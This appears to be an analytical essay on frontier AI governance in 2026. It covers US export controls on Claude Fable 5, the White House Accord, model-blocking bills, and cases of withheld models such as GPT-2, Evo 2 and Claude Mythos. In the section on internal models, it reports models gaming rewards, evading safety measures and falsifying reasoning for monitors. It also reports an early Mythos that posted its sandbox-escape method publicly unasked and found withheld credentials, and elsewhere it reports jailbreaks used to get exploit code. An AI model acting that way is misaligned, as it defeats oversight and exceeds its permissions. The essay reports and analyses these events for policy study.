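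The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have banned deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that takes effect in January instead requires disclosure, as California's law does. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a test meant to last two weeks lasted only ten days, which no one could learn from the published framework. But an audit of whether a company followed its own framework can't show that the framework's requirements are strict enough.

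### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government used a law written for the export of sensitive technology to keep an AI model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model for a few trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version.

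The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Commerce Department's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

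The second ground was also the stated reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in those countries could deploy the models, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

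Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added little harm, because other models could do the same thing. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over such a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

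This is a good answer to the Amazon report, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It is less convincing as an answer to the fear behind the order. Fable has Mythos's abilities underneath its safeguards, so a harmless bypass may still be a reason to look for a harmful one. Before the launch, testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a jailbreak that worked broadly and hadn't found one. The government would have needed better evidence than the Amazon report to show that they had missed one.

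The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the department had said in three published opinions that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent a letter asking which criteria the department had used, whether other available models had the same ability, and whether the department had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July a senior Commerce official told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

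The department eased its order on 26 June by exempting some trusted partners using Mythos, then withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable became available again the next day. According to Lutnick's letter, as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

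Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The reported conditions include no standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks, so other developers could learn little from them about avoiding a similar order.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. In the first proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker more ability than existing tools do, works for more kinds of attack, takes less effort to use, and is easier to find. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. But "existing tools" includes other AI models, so the same jailbreak would score lower each time a competitor released a stronger model.

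### Government testing before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for testing models. It required three agencies, including the National Security Agency, to design a classified test of hacking ability within 60 days, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The agencies also decide which scores make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then offer the government up to 30 days of early access to such a model.

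News reports differ on when those 30 days come. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts them before public release, while Sobhan puts them before release to trusted partners. If Sobhan is right, browser maintainers might also have to wait a month before using the flaw-finding model for repairs.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that nothing in the final executive order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of AI models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The licence requirement for Fable rested on export law, so it didn't formally conflict with the order, but a developer that had read only the order would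 not have expected it.

An official confirmed to CBS News that the government had finished the testing framework by 3 August, but gave no details about its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but a secret threshold is harder to justify because it prevents outsiders from telling whether the government treats similar models alike.

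The system may also be less voluntary than it looks, because a company that has seen the government shut off a competitor's model is unlikely to refuse a request for access to its own. While Fable was offline, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't quite the process the company thought was best. After the Fable order, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered the government's testers computing power for their research and staff to work beside them.

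### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into systems in unintended ways
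2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The second and third layers could catch mistakes like the one that left Anthropic's test models connected to the internet. But the accord is about whether controls work as intended, so a company could pass every check with controls designed to do very little. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model.

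The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Proposals for a power to block models

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

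| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for harm their models do to others unintentionally |
| FRONTIER Act | The government can block a model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer can't release a flaw-finding model until it gets approval, whereas the other kinds of rule rely on a regulator to notice the danger and act in time. As with drug-style approval, the case for this requirement is much stronger for open weights than for a small update to a hosted model.

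A power to block without standards, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, leaves more to the regulator's judgement. This discretion helps when a danger is new, but it could also lead to another decision like the one on Fable, in which the company learns the standard only after failing to meet it.

In November, Amodei set out an early outline for legislation with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace progress at the frontier. It would also let the government block risky training as well as releases, since a model can escape or be stolen before release. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must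 not build the technology first.

On the day it lost Fable, Anthropic likewise supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The test is sensible, though the company had an obvious interest in proposing it then. A law could meet it by requiring the regulator to name the threshold in advance, show the developer its evidence, decide by a deadline, and let the developer appeal. The law could also allow an emergency order before the regulator shows its evidence, provided the order expires if the evidence doesn't follow within, say, two weeks.

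Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, here by making them too expensive for smaller competitors. The worry is reasonable. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 4% for one with $500 million. Requiring approval for open weights could also remove the free models that compete with Anthropic's paid ones.

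Supporters can reply that the state laws place their main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up avoids most of the cost. Some of Amodei's proposals would also restrict the leading companies most, since a limit on using a much stronger new model for research mainly affects companies that have one. Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

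The reply works better for some rules than for others. Requiring companies to publish a risk assessment doesn't keep anybody out of the market, but an approval system might, particularly if the regulator hired most of its experts from the companies already in it. Congress could reduce that danger by paying for independent testers and requiring approval only for a few named capabilities. The accord deserves at least as much suspicion as Amodei's plan, because it lets six large companies develop the standards among themselves.

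### Which criteria have legal force

Lawmakers use severity more than any other criterion. Irreversibility appears only in European rules. The code treats effects that are hard or impossible to reverse as one feature that can help make a risk systemic. No American measure covered here has a separate test for irreversibility.

| Regime | Severity | Disruption | Irreversibility | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
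| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, without a figure for systemic risk | Yes, in incident reports | Yes, in incident reports and as a contributing feature | Partly, since a model similar to an assessed one can have lighter duties |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, with figures for deaths, injuries and losses | No | No | Yes, compared with sources other than foundation models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with figures | No | No | Partly, since the model must contribute materially |
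| Export order on Fable 5 | No figure, only an "unacceptable risk" of military use | No | No | No stated test |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No |

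## Models held back, and the grounds given

Companies themselves have made most decisions to hold back a model, and the best-known early case came years before any of them had a written policy for such decisions.

### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, but published only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. Its main evidence was the model's fluency. On subjects common in its training data, GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time. OpenAI had little evidence of how much harm the model would add.

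It then released the larger versions one at a time:

| Month in 2019 | Size of the version released (number of weights) |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Several universities studied the larger versions before OpenAI released them to the public. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own model, the same size as OpenAI's largest. They thought anyone could reproduce it with about $50,000 of computing. After that, withholding OpenAI's version delayed very few people.

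When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of that version's writing at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version that was already public, so the final release probably added little danger. Other partners found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, but the company didn't consider the detector reliable enough to use alone.

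The lack of visible misuse over nine months doesn't show whether the caution was justified, because misuse of a text generator is hard to detect. But the staged release let researchers compare each version with the last before OpenAI gave up control of the next, and the delay did little harm. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the same complaint recurred with Claude Mythos.

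### The viruses left out of Evo 2

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published the weights of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world. To make it harder to design a dangerous virus with the model, the institute had excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. It couldn't rely on monitoring users, since anyone could download Evo 2. The institute's tests showed that the model performed poorly on those viruses, as intended.

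Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, later undid part of this omission by retraining Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The retrained model was better at predicting unfamiliar viral sequences, but it identified variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity only slightly better than chance. The omission still provides some protection, because an attacker would need the data, some skill and computing power to retrain the model. It also leaves vaccine researchers with a model that contains little information about the viruses they study.

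### What testers found in Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and declined to offer it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking ability. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned by Mythos's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and link several of those into a complete attack.

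| Test | Result | Limits of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser | 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 managed two in several hundred attempts | The browser's outer defences were missing, and nearly every success used the same two flaws |
| Break open-source programs from about 7,000 starting points | Complete control of ten fully updated programs | One attempt from each starting point |
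| Attack a simulated company network | First model to finish, on a task that would take an expert over ten hours | Nobody was defending the network |
| Attack a simulated industrial system | Failed | Testers capped the computing it could use |

The attacks were also cheap and easy to request. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. The runs found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash any affected machine, along with several dozen other problems. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a way to take over a computer remotely overnight, and had a working exploit by morning.

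That last result probably matters most for deciding who gets access, because it suggests that a public release would help many of the opportunistic attackers described earlier.

### From February to June

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version |
| 7 April | Project Glasswing gives selected defenders access |
| 22 May | Anthropic says no company has strong enough safeguards to release such a model |
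| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, with new filters |

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, including technology companies and maintainers of important software. They could use Mythos only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests but didn't block the suspicious ones, because a defender testing a system often asks for the same things as an attacker. By June the programme had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

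Carlini and colleagues said they wanted the most important systems secured before similar models became widely available. They expect models like Mythos to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could benefit first if companies release them carelessly.

New filters ended the restriction, at least in part. When someone asks Fable 5 about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Before the launch, testers found no jailbreak that worked broadly, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

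Anthropic released the model only 18 days after the May statement. It had been working on the filters for months, so they may simply have become ready, but it had not published in advance what score would count as ready. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market. This doesn't show that the filing affected the decision, but a published standard would have made it easier to answer the suspicion that it did.

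The June release also gave different groups access to different abilities. The public got Mythos's skill at programming and office work, while vetted defenders got Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking restrictions. Anthropic also found that its new models could beat specialised ones at predicting how a genetic change affects the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill might help someone design a harmful virus, so the company blocked most biology requests, including harmless ones, and planned to exempt a small number of vetted researchers.

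Amodei counts the whole period from February to June as time given up for safety. In October he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*).

Defenders outside the company had less time than that. The period from 7 April to 9 June was 63 days, the same as the average time Landolt and colleagues use for installing a repair. If maintainers had fixed a flaw on the first day, the average user would have installed the fix on the last. In practice the head start lasted longer, because Fable's filters kept the hacking ability from the public. But by October Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3, the Chinese open model, nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits, so the first partners had a head start of about six months.

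### Did the head start lead to repairs?

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

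The public record had barely improved by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's ledger of open-source flaws, 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The earlier example assumed that maintainers with 12,000 flaws to repair could fix 150 a month, which now looks optimistic. Some of the reports were also poor. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

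VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and its figures cover only part of the programme. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. These could be most of the total, since The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws. Anthropic also admits that it may miss repairs that maintainers make without a public notice. So 217 undercounts the repairs, but it is still a bad sign for volunteer projects.

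Publishing a patch can create a new danger. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes, as *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains, and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A hospital that takes two months to install updates gains little from a quick patch and may be in more danger for a while.

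Opus 4.7, which Anthropic never withheld from the public, may be the most useful comparison. Companies used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Anthropic thinks this went faster mainly because the companies could change the code themselves instead of waiting for volunteers. If so, a shortage of people to make repairs limited the benefit of the head start more than a shortage of time did. Anthropic later said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

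### Did scarcity serve the company?

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He disputed that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and thought journalists repeated the claim because Anthropic made it. He also objected that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that the company wouldn't release the details.

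Some of this criticism is fair. Calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive, and few outsiders could check the claim. Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason for limiting access. When Fable came out, the company planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks, until it had enough computing capacity. It may have been short of capacity in April as well, although it did not say so in its announcement.

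But Anthropic's main worry was that Mythos could exploit flaws, and it was far better at this than the company's previous model. The case for restricting it therefore didn't depend on its being the best at *finding* flaws. The British institute also found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. Keeping details of unrepaired flaws secret is normal practice. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the industry needed time to prepare.

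The restriction could have been both right and good publicity. Anthropic gave up several months of sales and gained a reputation for having the most powerful model, and nobody outside the company can say which was worth more. Anthropic's self-interest is a better reason to demand outside testing than to dismiss the results.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI usually releases a model to everyone with strict safeguards and gives vetted defenders who apply a version that refuses less. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public and gave access only to partners it chose. OpenAI's approach can reach many more defenders, including small security firms that a company choosing its own partners would overlook. It also depends more on vetting and on the public safeguards, because a criminal can lie on an application or look for a jailbreak in the public version.

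OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches differed partly because Mythos did much better than GPT-5.5 in the simulated network attack described earlier. With the stronger Astra, OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach by at first limiting advanced hacking work to a small group.

The two companies' methods have since become more alike. With Fable and Mythos 5, Anthropic also had a version for the public and another for approved defenders. In October it expanded reduced-safeguard access for vetted security teams. Neither company has published figures showing whether invited partners or approved applicants fix more flaws, so it is hard to say which method works better.

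### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause lasts until the classifiers improve, but the quoted passage doesn't specify what score they have to reach.

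Johnson's article conflates the release pause with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. The release pause protects people from harm that users of a finished model might cause. The training delay gives Anthropic time to make the next model's weights harder to steal and to improve its *alignment*, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei also mentioned a third restriction, which limited how far Anthropic's own staff could use one frontier model while the company tested it and strengthened its monitoring.

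Amodei called such delays costly, but investors didn't seem to mind this one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, and a longer pause could still lose Anthropic customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left with no choice by circumstances.

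### Models that may never leave the company

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

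The sources gave two main reasons. Models trained with rewards become better at cheating to earn them, including by getting around safety measures. The most advanced models have also sometimes hidden their reasoning, or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them. The story has more than two dozen sources close to the work, which is a lot for a story like this. But they are anonymous, and readers can't tell how common the view is without knowing how many colleagues disagree.

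An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that Anthropic's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic may hold back even when this is costly.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos supports that reply. During a test, an early version escaped from a sealed computer, as instructed, and emailed the researcher in charge. It then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In other cases, early versions found passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. The company says the escaped model never gained access to its own weights, and reports no clear attempts by the final version to cover up wrongdoing. For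 the first time, it also held a safety review before letting staff use a model widely, but the review lasted 24 hours, which is very short for finding behaviour this rare.

Internal use can be riskier than public use in some ways. Members of the public can send a hosted model questions, but staff may let it write company code, run experiments and help train its successor. A model could sabotage the company's safety research much more easily from inside. The Hugging Face intrusion also involved unreleased models.

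Keeping the best models internal would also prevent outsiders from testing them, while the companies went on benefiting from them. Those benefits can be large. An unreleased version of Claude, for example, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mills reports that some people favour keeping the models internal and selling products based on them for science, business and other fields. That would limit misuse by customers but do little about a model that its own developer can't control. The developer would have to restrict internal use of such a model as well, or stop training.

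### Which criterion did the work?

Companies usually give several reasons at once for holding back a model. One way to tell which reasons mattered is to ask, for each one, whether the decision would still make sense without it.

| Case | Criterion that did most of the work | Did a written policy require it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Irreversibility of publishing weights, with added harm uncertain | No, OpenAI had no such policy |
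| Evo 2's missing viruses | Severity, and irreversibility of publishing weights | No capability threshold triggered it |
| Mythos Preview | Added harm and disruption | No |
| Fable 5's blocked topics | Added harm and severity | Partly, for some biology filters |
| OpenAI's trusted access | Severity, through the High and Critical thresholds | Yes for safeguards, though not for this exact form |
| November 2026 pause | Probably severity and added harm | Anthropic presents it as voluntary |

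OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages is better explained by its inability to recall the model than by the severity of the feared harms. Those harms were real but mostly not severe by the standard OpenAI later adopted. If OpenAI could have recalled the model, it could have published the full version in February and withdrawn it as soon as problems appeared.

Mythos was different because Anthropic hosted it and could cut off access. Severity was one ground for restricting it, since Anthropic warned of harm to economies, public safety and national security. But severity alone would be a reason to withhold the model until it could no longer cause such harm, and Anthropic wanted a temporary restriction. A temporary restriction makes sense only if maintainers needed time, which is the argument from disruption. The case for restriction also required added harm, because restricting Mythos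 would have achieved little if public models already wrote exploits as well as it did.

For Fable, Anthropic explicitly uses added harm as a criterion. It says the model could give attackers help that they couldn't get from other sources, such as an internet search engine. This baseline is close to OpenAI's from 2021. Three days later, when the government ordered the company to restrict Fable, Anthropic defended the model by comparing it with other AI models. It therefore used the stricter baseline, search engines, to justify its own filters and the looser one, other AI models, to oppose the order. The two comparisons don't strictly contradict each other, because the first was about the model's whole ability and the second was about one jailbreak. But a regulator would want the company to choose its baseline before it knows which result would support its position.

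Written policies did not require all of these measures. The clearest requirement is OpenAI's rule that models rated High or Critical need safeguards. Anthropic says in a footnote that its decision on Mythos "does not stem from" its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no threshold for hacking. Amodei likewise describes the steps announced in November as voluntary.

A company that goes beyond its policy can respond to a danger the policy doesn't cover, and Anthropic was right not to wait for a new threshold before restricting Mythos. But a company can lift a voluntary restriction as freely as it imposed it. Anthropic decided for itself in June that its filters were good enough, and unless it publishes a standard first, it will also decide for itself when to end the November pause.
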